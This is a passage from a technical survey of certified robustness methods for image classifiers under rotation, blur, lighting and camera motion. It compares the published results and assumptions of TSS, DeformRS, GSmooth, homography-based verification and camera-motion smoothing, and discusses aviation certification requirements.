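| 56 | 200 | 0.499 | 0.0% | 3.4% |

With 556 coarse angles, neighbouring samples are 0.036 degrees apart. For rotation alone with noise of 0.05, a distance of 0.050 requires 84% of the vote at every sampled angle, and a distance of 0.131 requires 99.6%. More noise enlarges the balls, so fewer angles are needed, but it makes the pictures harder to recognize.

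Taking a full vote of 10,000 copies at each of 556 angles would require about 5.6 million runs of the network. Li and colleagues avoid most of them by ending each vote as soon as its radius exceeds M and by rejecting an image at the first angle that fails. With these shortcuts, certification took 53 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image at 10 degrees and 39 minutes for an ImageNet photograph at 30 degrees.

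For rotation alone, certified accuracy on MNIST was 97.4% for rotations of up to 50 degrees. On CIFAR-10 it was 70.6% for 10 degrees and 63.6% for 30. The next table shows the ImageNet results, along with accuracy under the strongest attack Li and colleagues tried.

| ImageNet transformation | TSS, certified | TSS, unchanged images | TSS, under attack | Ordinary network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
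| Rotation up to 30° | 30.4% | 46.2% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling up to 30% | 26.4% | 50.8% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
| Rotation up to 30°, brightness up to 0.2 | 26.8% | 45.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% |

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is heavy for pixel values between 0 and 1. In the rotation test, the vote's accuracy on unchanged photographs is 28 percentage points below the ordinary network's 74.4%. The vote gains almost no accuracy against the rotation attacks, and it does worse than the ordinary network against scaling. Li and colleagues comment that a single rotation or scaling is too weak to fool even an undefended model. Such a model might be robust for more images than TSS can certify, but nobody has proved this at this size. The vote has a clear advantage only when brightness changes as well.

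TSS uses the same circular mask as Fischer and colleagues. This removes one mismatch with real cameras, since it no longer matters whether the corners contain black fill or new scenery.

### DeformRS: what the vote has to know

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) describes a rotation as a deformation field, which gives the displacement from each pixel of the new image to its source position. Translation, scaling and shearing can be described the same way. The parametric version of the method adds random noise to the field's parameters, such as the angle, for each prediction in the vote.

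For rotation the noise is uniform between −λ and λ. Suppose the centre of this range moves by an angle θ. A share θ/(2λ) of the old angles then drops out and an equal share of new ones comes in. At worst, the leading class A loses that share of the vote and the runner-up B gains it, so A stays ahead as long as

|θ| < λ × (p_A − p_B).

With λ = 36 degrees and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the certificate covers 28.8 degrees.

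This proof has no interpolation error, because the vote always starts from the original image. For an attack angle θ and a random angle e, it rotates the original once by θ + e. A deployed system that receives an image already rotated by θ can only rotate it again by e, which gives a different picture. The certificate does not cover a vote over these twice-rotated images. In Fischer and colleagues' test of the heuristic radius on CIFAR-10, rotating the original once produced no violations, but rotating twice produced violations on 10 of 30 images.

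The assumption is easiest to see in the extreme case where λ is 180 degrees. The vote on the original then covers the full circle, so changing θ only reorders the same set of pictures, and the vote is constant for every classifier, however fragile. Alfarra and colleagues tested this setting among others and report the best result over all values of λ.

The method certified 96.9% of MNIST images for rotations up to 30 degrees, and 91.8% of CIFAR-10 images and 39% of ImageNet images for rotations up to 10 degrees. It also handles all six parameters of an affine field together, so it covers any combination of rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. For combined rotation up to 10 degrees, scaling up to 20% and shifts up to 5 pixels, it certified 50.4% of CIFAR-10 images. These figures apply to software that holds the original image and applies the total deformation in one step, not to a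 system that receives an already rotated image and classifies it by vote.

A more general version displaces every pixel independently, so it covers any deformation whose displacement field has a small l2 norm. It certified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2 pixels. But as with norm balls of pixel changes, this radius covers only very small movements of the whole image. Shifting a 32-by-32 image by one pixel moves 1,024 pixels and gives a field with norm 32, so a radius of 2 covers a shift of only 0.06 pixels.

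### Are the published figures comparable?

Alfarra and colleagues list DeepG at 87.8% for CIFAR-10 rotations up to 10 degrees, while Li and colleagues and Fischer and colleagues give 62.5%. Both numbers are right, but 87.8% is a share of correctly classified images and 62.5% is a share of all images. Alfarra and colleagues compare the 87.8% with their own 91.8%, which is a share of all images, so their table understates the gap between the two methods. The table also uses figures for Fischer and colleagues from the conference version, before the bug fix. Alfarra and colleagues do say that most of the rival methods are not directly comparable with theirs because the assumed attacker differs.

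The baselines in Li and colleagues' comparison also have weaknesses. They list Semantify-NN at "≤ 92.48%" for MNIST rotations of 50 degrees, which is a calculated upper bound rather than a measured result. The average certified rotation was 46.24 degrees, so at most 46.24/50 of the images can reach 50 degrees, and the true share could be far lower. They ran DeepG for about 1,000 seconds per image and obtained at most 85.8% for 30-degree rotations on MNIST. Super-DeepG has since used narrower pieces to certify 98 of 100 images in less than a second each.

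With these corrections, the results for CIFAR-10 rotations up to 10 degrees are as follows. All percentages are shares of all test images.

| Method | Correct before rotation | Certified | Seconds per image | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-DeepG | 74% | 65% | 7.6 | The network itself, with certainty |
| FGV with CGT training | 80.5% | 63.2% | about 1 | The network itself, with certainty |
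| Fischer and colleagues, separate E per image | 43% | 37% | 144 | A double vote, with 99% confidence |
| TSS | 83.2% | 70.6% | 53 | A pixel-noise vote, with 99.9% confidence |
| DeformRS | not reported | 91.8% | not reported | A vote that starts from the original, with 99.9% confidence |

The rows still differ in network, training, hardware and number of test images, so a gap of a few points between TSS and the deterministic methods means little. Running every method on the same network would not make the comparison fair either, because each method needs its own preparation. When Fischer and colleagues added their circular mask to DeepG's CIFAR-10 test, DeepG certified 32 of 100 images instead of 65, and retraining the network with the mask lowered this to 23.

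For small images, smoothing therefore offers no clear advantage for rotation, and it adds a vote to every prediction. TSS uses the ordinary vote over pixel noise and performs its thousands of rotations only during certification. Fischer and colleagues' double vote also has to rotate each incoming image many times.

The deterministic tools have no comparable result for large photographs, since Super-DeepG's hardest test was TinyImageNet. Of the methods compared here, only TSS has certificates that cover every angle in the range for full ImageNet photographs and still apply when the system receives the rotated picture.

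## Transformations without a formula: learned models of blur and natural variation

An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light over a disc. Doing this twice does not give another disc, so defocus blur is not resolvable, and the TSS proof for Gaussian blur does not apply. The same is true of zoom blur, which averages the picture at several magnifications, and of pixelation, which replaces blocks of pixels with single values. Each would need its own derivation, like the one TSS has for rotation. Changes in the lighting of a real scene have no simple formula. Several research groups have therefore trained models of such changes on data and certified classifiers over the images those models can produce.

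### GSmooth: a network that imitates the transformation

Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a surrogate, a network that imitates a transformation, on examples generated by software. For an image x and a strength k, the surrogate computes

H(F₁(k) + F₂(x)).

F₁ turns the strength into a long list of numbers, and F₂ does the same for the image. H turns the sum of the two lists, called the hidden layer, into an image. For each copy in the vote, GSmooth draws a random strength with standard deviation σ₁ and adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ₂ to every number in the hidden layer. It then classifies the image that H produces.

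Suppose the system receives an image that already has blur of strength k. If k grows a little, the numbers in F₂ of the received image shift. Part of this shift is the same as if the random strength had grown by that amount, and the noise on the strength covers it, as it does for brightness. The rest of the shift arises because the transformation does not compose, and the hidden noise covers it in the way that pixel noise covers pixel changes. If r is the fastest rate at which this remainder can grow with k, the vote cannot change as long as

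|k| < Φ⁻¹(p) / √(1/σ₁² + r²/σ₂²).

When r is zero, this is the TSS formula, σ₁ × Φ⁻¹(p). With σ₁ = 0.25, σ₂ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the range is 0.32 for r = 0 and 0.26 for r = 0.3.

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Hao and colleagues use their own strength scales for the last four rows.

| Transformation | CIFAR-10, GSmooth | CIFAR-10, TSS | CIFAR-100, GSmooth | CIFAR-100, TSS |
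|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 67.4% | 63.6% | 22.1% | 21.0% |
| Translation up to 20 pixels | 82.2% | 80.8% | 42.2% | 41.3% |
| Contrast and brightness up to 0.4 | 82.5% | 82.4% | 42.3% | 41.4% |
| Rotation up to 10° | 65.6% | 70.6% | 33.2% | 36.7% |
| Scaling up to 30% | 54.3% | 58.8% | 31.2% | 37.8% |
| Rotational blur | 39.7% | – | 27.2% | – |
| Zoom blur | 44.6% | – | 14.2% | – |
| Defocus blur | 25.0% | – | 13.1% | – |
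| Pixelation | 45.3% | – | 30.2% | – |

TSS does better on rotation and scaling, for which it has a specially designed bound. GSmooth's contribution is the last four rows, which include rotational blur, the smear caused by a rolling camera.

Hao and colleagues also searched for blur strengths that cause errors on CIFAR-10. Under this attack, the GSmooth classifier correctly classified 25.5% of images with defocus blur and 45.0% with rotational blur, compared with 16.6% and 33.1% for an ordinary network. GSmooth's certified accuracy is close to its accuracy under attack, so a better proof could raise certified accuracy only slightly for these classifiers.

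The formula covers images that the surrogate produces, so applying it to a real transformation assumes that the surrogate imitates that transformation well. Hao and colleagues prove that if the surrogate's image is always within an l2 distance ε of the real one, the certified range shrinks by at most a fraction Aε, where A depends on the surrogate but not on the classifier. They say that their results include this correction, but they report neither the value of ε nor a way to bound it over every strength in the range. Training only reduces the average error on random examples, so the certificates for real defocus blur or pixelation depend on an error limit that nobody has proved. Hao and colleagues also find r by numerical search, which can stop short of the true maximum and make the certified range too long.

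Hao and colleagues use snow to illustrate their aim, but they do not certify any weather effects. Their surrogate's only parameter is strength, whereas the pattern of falling snowflakes also differs each time.

### Bounding the chance of failure

Running the real transformation instead of a learned model avoids imitation error, but random sampling then gives only an average-case guarantee. *CC-Cert* (2021), by Pautov and colleagues, takes this approach and bounds the chance that a classifier's prediction changes when the transformation's parameters are random.

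Let Z be the largest change in any class probability when the image is transformed. If the top class leads the runner-up by 2d, the prediction cannot change while Z is below d. By the Chernoff-Cramér inequality, the chance that Z reaches d is at most

(average of e^(tZ)) / e^(td)

for any positive t. The method transforms the image with many random parameters, estimates the average from these samples and picks the t that gives the lowest bound. It then repeats the estimate several times, keeps the highest bound and divides it by a number below 1 as a safety margin. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) uses this procedure to evaluate compressed networks.

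The repeats and the margin matter because a sample can miss rare failures. Suppose d is 0.4, and Z is 0.5 for one parameter value in a thousand and 0 for the rest. A sample of 500 has a 61% chance of missing every bad value. If it does, the estimated bound at t = 20 is about 0.0003, although the true chance of Z reaching 0.4 is 0.001. With ten repeats, the chance that all ten samples miss every bad value is below 1%.

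Counting mistakes avoids this problem but gives a higher bound. If all 500 predictions are right, then with 99.9% confidence at most 1.4% of random parameters cause a mistake. Both approaches apply to the plain classifier, without a vote, and can handle any transformation that software can run.

### Learning a set from pairs of images

No simple program can relight an arbitrary photograph, but one can photograph the same scene under different lights. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) learn a set of changes from pairs of such photographs. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, whose encoder takes the original image x and the changed image and summarizes the change as a latent code z, a list of a few hundred numbers. The decoder g rebuilds the changed image from x and z. They train the model to rebuild images accurately while keeping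 the codes close to a normal distribution that it can predict from x alone.

After suitable rescaling of the codes, the learned set consists of all images g(z, x) with z of length at most ε. Wong and Kolter choose ε large enough to cover the code of every validation pair. They prove that if the autoencoder does well enough on its training objective for a pair, the set contains a close approximation of the changed image. The theorem does not guarantee that the autoencoder will do well on a new scene.

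To certify a classifier, the method adds normal noise to the code and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on the decoded images. The code can move by up to the usual radius, σ × Φ⁻¹(p), without changing the result of the vote. As in DeformRS, every copy in the vote starts from the original image, so a system that receives only the changed image cannot run this vote.

Wong and Kolter first tried this on twelve artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images at the highest severity, including blur, fog, frost and snow. Their most heavily smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 39.4% at a radius of 3.9, the median length of the codes, and 0% at 10.2, the 75th percentile. Code length depends on the type of corruption. The certificates at 3.9 provide little assurance against weather, because even a radius of 5 leaves out fog, frost and snow, though it includes all the defocus blur,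 motion blur and JPEG compression.

The lighting experiments used about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. A model trained under one fixed light labelled 37.2% of test pixels correctly, and 14.9% when an attacker could choose any lighting in the learned set. Training on all the lighting conditions raised these figures to 45.2% and 27.1%. Training against attacks within the learned set gave 41.7% and 35.4%.

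A separate model, trained for smoothing, labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly, and 12.4% had a certificate at the median code length of 7.35. Wong and Kolter describe this as certifying robustness to half of lighting perturbations, but that holds only for those 12.4% of pixels, and "half" means half of the lighting changes in their dataset. At the full radius of 17, the attacks began to produce dark shadows that hid objects, so the learned set also contains images for which a model can't reasonably be expected to give the same answer.

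### Deterministic proofs over latent codes

A verifier can also treat the decoder as extra layers in front of the classifier, as Semantify-NN does with hue. This would give a deterministic certificate, but good decoders are large. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) tried this approach on a network that classifies gender from faces in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. With their largest decoder, the verifier proved none of the 100 properties, found counterexamples for 21 and ran out of time on the other 79.

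Their alternative leaves out the decoder. They split the classifier into early layers, which turn an image into features, and later layers, which turn the features into a class. They then train an invertible layer that converts the features into a latent code. For a set of codes, the verifier processes only the inverse of that layer and the later layers of the classifier. On the same faces, it proved 95 or 96 of the 100 properties, depending on where they split the network, and took less than two seconds for each.

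Each property covered a straight line between the codes of two images, such as a face and its flipped version. For a ResNet18 that classifies traffic signs, the verifier proved 96 of 100 such properties for changes in the sign's pose. However, the proof covers a real picture of an intermediate pose only if its code lies exactly on the line. Hanspal and Lomuscio state that they cannot guarantee that their sets are complete. They measured how far the codes of intermediate poses were from the line and found small distances for most properties, but even a small distance leaves the picture outside the proof.

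A box around an image's code would allow for some mismatch. When Hanspal and Lomuscio let every number in the code vary, the widest range they could verify was ±0.01, and they could verify fewer than 10% of properties at that range. The codes are roughly standard normal, so 0.01 is about 1% of a standard deviation.

### Noise shaped by neighbouring images

Pairs of images are not always available. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) instead infer plausible changes from how similar images in a dataset differ. For each image x, they find its 500 nearest neighbours by l2 distance. Principal component analysis then gives the directions in which the neighbours vary and the variance λ along each. For the vote, they add normal noise with standard deviation σ√λ along each of these directions and none in any other.

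Dividing the coordinate along each direction by its √λ turns this into ordinary smoothing, with radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). In pixel space, the certified set is an ellipsoid around x that extends R√λ along each direction, so it is longer in directions where the neighbours differ more.

Niazi and colleagues tested this on a network that detects smiles in CelebA photographs. At σ = 0.5, they certified 92% of 100 test images, against 45% with ordinary pixel noise. These figures count every correctly classified image with a certified radius above zero, however small. The comparison also favours their method because the same σ gives very different amounts of noise. The typical l2 size of the noise was 194 for pixel noise and 30 for noise shaped by the neighbours. They therefore ran further tests with the sizes matched:

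| Noise | Certified at σ = 0.5 | Certified at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise, same σ | 45% | 45% |
| Pixel noise, matched size | 80% | 47% |
| Equal noise in all neighbour directions, matched size | 89% | 82% |
| Noise shaped by the neighbours | 91% | 86% |

At σ = 0.5, most of the gap comes from the amount of noise. At σ = 1, restricting the noise to the neighbours' directions makes a large difference, while scaling it by their variance adds only four points. The 45% means little, because under heavy pixel noise the network labels nearly every face as not smiling. Networks used in smoothing are usually retrained to cope with noise, but Niazi and colleagues did not retrain theirs.

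A pixel-noise certificate covers a ball that extends a short distance in all 150,528 dimensions, while the ellipsoid lies in a subspace of at most 500 dimensions. The ellipsoid certificate therefore does not cover a real change that moves the image even slightly out of that subspace.

The guarantee also requires the noise to keep the shape computed for x. If the system receives a changed image z from inside the ellipsoid, it will look up the neighbours of z, which may differ from those of x, and so may run the vote with different noise. The certificate does not cover that vote. To run the certified vote, the system would need to know the original image.

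It is also unclear whether the correct label stays the same throughout the ellipsoid. Niazi and colleagues report that their noise alters smiles and opens or closes mouths, and present this as evidence that the changes are meaningful. For a smile detector, though, altering a smile can change the correct label, just as rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9.

### Whether real changes lie inside the learned set

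A proof over a learned set is useful only if real changes lie in or near the set. Wong and Kolter measured this on test pairs by searching the set for the image closest to the real changed one. The mean squared error per pixel value was about 0.005 for the CIFAR-10 corruptions and 0.006 for lighting. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these errors correspond to l2 distances of roughly 3.9 for a CIFAR-10 image and 20 for the 125-by-187-pixel lighting photographs.

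A second vote over pixel noise could in principle cover this gap, as Fischer and colleagues did for interpolation errors. But their CIFAR-10 certificates allowed for an error of only 0.55, so the learned sets would have to be much more accurate for this to work. The learned sets' errors are also averages, so the gap for a particular image may be larger.

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, argue that generative networks easily learn blur and contrast but not lens flare, which can appear suddenly as a camera moves. Because a network's output changes continuously, a set that includes the image with and without flare must also include unrealistic images in between. For such effects, they propose using a classifier to predict which pixels the flare will hit, then setting those pixels to white. They evaluate their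 learned models by checking whether modelled and real measurements lead to similar position estimates or control commands. This can reveal a poor model, but it cannot prove that the next real image will lie inside the learned set.

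## A camera that moves in front of a flat scene: traffic signs and runways

When a camera moves, the change in its picture usually depends on the distance to everything in view. If the scene is flat, like a road sign or a runway, the position of one plane determines all those distances, and an exact formula gives the new picture. Durand and colleagues, from the air-taxi company Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, used this formula to extend PWL, the bent-line method for in-plane rotations, to camera motion.

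The formula is a homography, a 3 by 3 matrix that takes each point in one picture of a plane to the matching point in another:

H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹.

K holds the camera's focal length and image centre, both in pixels. K⁻¹ turns a pixel into a ray, the bracket converts the ray to the moved camera's coordinates, and K turns the result back into a pixel. Six numbers describe the change in camera pose. Three are angles that determine the rotation R: roll tips the picture sideways, pitch points the camera up or down, and yaw turns it left or right. The other three are the distances moved, which make up t. The vector n gives the direction the plane faces, and d is its distance from the camera. Since the formula divides t by d, a movement of 1 metre has half the effect on a plane twice as far away.

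### The yaw case

If the camera only turns, t is zero and the formula no longer depends on the plane, so the result holds for scenes of any shape.

Take a pixel in the new picture that lies a pixels to the right of the centre and b pixels below it. With focal length f, its ray points in the direction (a, b, f). If the camera has turned by a yaw angle ψ, the same ray in the old camera's coordinates is

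(a cos ψ + f sin ψ, b, f cos ψ − a sin ψ).

The last number is the depth along the old viewing direction. Dividing by it and multiplying by f gives the source position in the old picture:

a₀ = f (a cos ψ + f sin ψ) / (f cos ψ − a sin ψ)

b₀ = f b / (f cos ψ − a sin ψ).

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 43 pixels had taken an MNIST image, which is 28 pixels wide. If the camera yaws by 5 degrees, the central pixel of the new image takes its value from a point 3.8 pixels further right in the original. A column 20 pixels high at the right edge comes from one 20.7 pixels high in the original, and a column of the same height at the left edge comes from one 19.5 pixels high. A square sign therefore becomes a slight trapezium, which no combination of in-plane rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting can produce.

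The formula divides by the depth, so it is undefined when the depth reaches zero, at tan ψ = f/a. There the new ray runs parallel to the old image plane and never meets it. As ψ passes this angle, the source position jumps from far out on one side to far out on the other, because the ray now points behind the old camera. The method needs a finite slope limit to prove its bounds, and no such limit holds across this jump.

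For the pixel at the right edge in the example, the critical angle is 72 degrees. Durand and colleagues found critical angles between 72 and 90 degrees in their experiments, far outside the ranges they certified. The match at 72 degrees suggests that their focal lengths were about as large, relative to the image, as the one in the example. Moving the camera forward or backward causes a similar break at a distance that depends on the pixel and on the camera's height above the plane.

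### Building and checking the bounds

Within a safe range, the method builds its bounds as PWL does, with two lines on each side of each pixel's curve. The homography changes the slope limit that determines how far to shift the lines. For the lower lines, the slope of the violation is at most

L is the steepest slope of the lines, plus the horizontal brightness change per pixel times the horizontal speed of the source position, plus the same product for the vertical direction.

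Each factor is the largest value it can take in the range. In the example, the source position of the right-edge pixel moves horizontally by at most 0.89 pixels per degree for yaw up to 5 degrees. Between two angles ψ₁ and ψ₂, the violation J cannot exceed

(J(ψ₁) + J(ψ₂))/2 + L (ψ₂ − ψ₁)/2.

The search for the largest violation stops at a tolerance of 0.01, and VENUS then checks the network.

In April 2026, Durand and colleagues corrected their code, which had left the slope of the lines out of L. If L is too small, a line can cross the curve, which would make the certificate invalid. They do not state whether the correction changed any published result.

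### Benchmark networks

They tested networks from past verification contests on 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The table shows the percentage certified, with the number of timeouts in brackets. The MNIST network has two layers, and the two CIFAR-10 networks differ in width.

| Camera change | MNIST | CIFAR-10, base | CIFAR-10, wide | Traffic signs |
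|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 73 (11) | 0 |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 (1) | 5 (47) | 0 |
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 (1) | 6 (50) | 0 |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 19 (33) | 0 |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 85 (3) | 0 |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 33 (28) | 0 |

On the traffic-sign network, 178 of the 600 runs timed out, and verification took an average of 89 minutes per image on a laptop. For CIFAR-10, building the bounds was the slow part, at 31 minutes per image.

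Durand and colleagues note that roll is exactly a plane rotation and that sideways motion, in their setup, is exactly a shear. They suggest that networks cope better with these because training often includes them and because pixel attacks resemble them more closely. I expect how far the pixels move to matter at least as much. A roll of 5 degrees moves a pixel that is ten pixels from the centre by 0.9 pixels, while a yaw of 5 degrees moves the whole digit by about four pixels. The figures do not separate the effect of distance from that of familiarity.

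The ranges in metres are hard to interpret because their effect depends on the camera's distance from the plane. The paper does not give this distance for these images, and a handwritten digit has no natural camera height.

For yaw on MNIST, the certified share fell steadily as the range grew:

| Yaw up to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

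With the focal length from the example, turning the camera 10 degrees shifts the digit by 7.6 pixels, more than a quarter of the picture's width, so many of these failures may be real misclassifications. Loose bounds probably contribute too. When the range for plane rotations grew from 5 to 20 degrees, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds more than doubled on MNIST and more than tripled on CIFAR-10. Durand and colleagues say the usual remedy is to split the range.

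### Not certified, or shown to fail?

An image may lack a certificate because the verifier ran out of time. For yaw on the wide CIFAR-10 network, the verifier certified 6 of 100 images and timed out on 50, so it found wrong answers from the network on at most 44. With enough time, it could have certified anywhere from 6% to 56% of the images.

In the other 422 traffic-sign runs, the verifier finished and found an image in the enclosure that the network misclassifies, though not necessarily one that any camera pose produces. The tolerance of 0.01, about two and a half steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, leaves slack around each pixel's curve. The traffic-sign networks were already known to be fragile under small pixel changes, so this slack alone might prevent certification.

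One could check whether each counterexample is a real mistake by computing the actual picture for its camera pose and running the network on it. Durand and colleagues do not report such a test. Their results show that these networks lack certificates for camera motion, but not how often camera motion causes a mistake.

A camera that turns by 5 degrees also brings new scenery into view, about 13% of the picture's width in the example, which the formula cannot reconstruct from the original picture. The main tests filled the gap with black. On CIFAR-10, with yaw up to 2.5 degrees, the certified share was 34% with black filling and 42% with either repeated edge pixels or mirroring. At 5 degrees, the shares were 7%, 8% and 9%, in the same order. Mirroring made no difference to the traffic-sign results. The artificial border therefore explains some failures at small angles but few at larger ones.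 A camera that records a wider view than the network uses could supply real scenery instead.

### The runway classifier

The case closest to practice is a network that decides whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot choose between continuing an approach and going around. It was trained on LARD, a public dataset that Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) built mostly from Google Earth views. The training set has 14,433 pictures of 32 runways. Ducoffe and colleagues defined the approach cone for these pictures as 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point on the runway, with yaw and roll within 10 degrees either way and pitch from −8 to 0 degrees. They restricted the main task to clear daylight and fully visible runways.

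Durand and colleagues used only pictures with a known distance to the runway, which excluded the hundred or so frames from real landing videos in LARD. They shrank the pictures from 2448 by 2648 pixels to 32 by 32 so that the verifier could handle them, and dropped borderline cases in which the runway was neither clearly visible nor practically absent. On the test set, the network recognized 161 of 187 visible runways and falsely detected a runway in 36 of 469 pictures without one.

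They then sampled images that the network had classified correctly. They certified only 16% of these for camera translations of 10 cm, and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. They do not report the number of timeouts for this test.

The 16% is surprisingly low. An aircraft 1 km out on a 3-degree descent is about 52 metres up. Moving its camera 10 cm sideways shifts the ground at the bottom of a 32-pixel picture by roughly 16 × 0.1/52, or 0.03 pixels. If the calculation used the aircraft's true height, the certificates failed on a change almost invisible at this resolution, and loose bounds may well be the reason. The network's training had no robustness objective, but it included random rotations of up to 10 degrees, shifts and perspective changes, all much larger than the certified ranges. The network may therefore handle most 1-degree rotations correctly, even if this can't be proved.

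### What the formula takes for granted

The proof assumes a flat scene, a lens whose distortion is known and corrected, and no object that hides or uncovers part of the scene as the camera moves. It also assumes constant light, because the formula moves brightness values without changing them. The proof therefore doesn't cover glare, shadow or a new exposure setting.

The scene does not need to be flat if the camera only rotates. Flatness also matters little when the camera moves 10 cm and a runway is hundreds of metres away, because the trees and buildings beside the runway shift almost exactly as the ground does. It matters more for traffic signs. If a car moves 1 metre sideways, a sign 10 metres away moves five times as far across the picture as a wall 50 metres away. The formula treats both as parts of one plane, so scenes like this need a model of their depth.

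### What aviation regulators ask for

In aviation, "certification" means a regulator's approval of an aircraft or its equipment, and a robustness certificate could at most be part of the evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) builds its guidance around "learning assurance". Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that an applicant must show that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, and that the model is robust and generalizes well enough. The evidence includes tests on independent data that reflect operating conditions, numerical bounds on generalization, and proof of resilience to small input changes. In a paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) ties such evidence to a declared operational domain and asks whether it covers abnormal and edge-case conditions.

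The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, starts with low-risk uses of models that no longer change in service. The roadmap acknowledges that existing software guidance is inadequate for these models because nobody can trace a network's weights back to written requirements. It mentions criteria for choosing formal methods as a possible part of the solution. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA also expects applicants to set requirements for a model's "sensitivity", the change in output when the input is perturbed. A robustness certificate gives an upper bound on this change.

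Neither regulator prescribes a tool. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a study with the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, found that formal methods can help assess stability and robustness for several key objectives, but recommended no particular method. The joint industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324, might eventually give more guidance. The *WG 114* page of the EUROCAE group writing the standard still lists it as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026.

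To use a homography proof, an applicant could work out how far mounting error and vibration might shift the camera, then certify the network over that range on test pictures from the whole operational domain. The applicant would also have to show that the network on the aircraft behaves like the one the verifier checked. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA requires evidence that moving a model to its onboard hardware does not degrade it, and that the FAA wants evidence about the deployed system itself. Good results would support a claim about sensitivity to camera pose, but they would not show that the network recognizes an unfamiliar runway, because each proof starts from a picture the network already classifies correctly.

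Covering LARD's approach cone directly would be much harder than covering a loose mount. Dividing its three angle ranges into one-degree steps gives 20 × 8 × 20 = 3,200 combinations for a single aircraft position, and the aircraft can be anywhere in a cone more than 5 km long. *LARD 2.0* (2026) narrows the cone, divides it into segments and labels which pictures belong to the operational domain. This makes it clearer what a certified share refers to.

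Such evidence would currently count only for less critical systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first reject learned components at the two highest assurance levels, which apply where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The first version of ED-324 will also exclude those levels. A system that advises on runway visibility while a pilot remains in charge could fall below them, but a network that lands the aircraft by itself probably would not.

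## A camera that moves through a reconstructed 3D scene

The homographies that Durand and colleagues used treat the whole scene as one plane, so they cannot show the parts of a building that emerge from behind a sign as a car drives past. Several groups have therefore reconstructed a scene in 3D and then certified a network over the pictures a camera would take of the reconstruction.

### A vote over random camera poses

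In *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (2022), Hu, Liu and colleagues use a point cloud, a large set of points that each have a position and a colour. To render a picture, they project every point onto a camera's image plane. If several points land in the same pixel, the pixel takes the colour of the nearest one.

The test scene, MetaRoom, is a simulated room with one of 20 household objects, such as an apple, a laptop or a wine glass, on a table in the middle. The scene's points are 2.5 mm apart. In the test pictures, the camera is 2.8 metres from the table and has a focal length of 386 pixels. Moving it 5 cm sideways shifts the object in the image by 386 × 0.05/2.8 ≈ 6.9 pixels, but a wall three metres further away by only 3.3.

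The network votes on pictures rendered from random poses around the original one. Each picture is rendered directly from the scene, not from an earlier picture, so two successive movements exactly equal one combined movement. This avoids interpolation error, and the point cloud supplies the scenery that enters the frame. The proof for brightness therefore applies here too, and the vote's result is certified for movements along one axis of up to σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is now the standard deviation of the random movement.

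The theorem also covers movement in all three directions combined with rotation about one fixed axis. It assumes that when one camera motion follows another, their distances and angles add up. This is not strictly true, because turning the camera changes which way is "forward". The theorem still holds if the random movement is equally strong in all three directions, because rotation then doesn't change its distribution. The experiments avoid the problem by changing only one of the six motion parameters at a time.

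Hu and colleagues used 120 test pictures, 1,000 random poses per picture and 99% confidence. These are their results for ResNet-50. In the last two columns, a picture counts only if the prediction was right at all 100 poses they tried within the range.

| Camera movement | Vote, certified | Vote, original pose | Vote, 100 poses | Network alone, 100 poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward or backward, up to 10 cm | 81.7% | 86.7% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
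| Sideways, up to 5 cm | 70.8% | 86.7% | 80.0% | 63.3% |
| Up or down, up to 5 cm | 89.2% | 94.2% | 90.8% | 84.2% |
| Roll, up to 7° | 88.3% | 95.0% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| Pitch, up to 2.5° | 86.7% | 94.2% | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Yaw, up to 2.5° | 96.7% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 93.3% |

For every movement except sideways, certified accuracy is within five percentage points of the accuracy at 100 poses, so a better proof could raise it only slightly. The ranges are large enough to matter, since a yaw of 2.5 degrees shifts the whole picture by 17 pixels, more than a tenth of its width. However, each row comes from a network trained on random movements of that one kind, so no single network has all six certificates. Without this training, certified accuracy for forward and backward movement was 55.8%.

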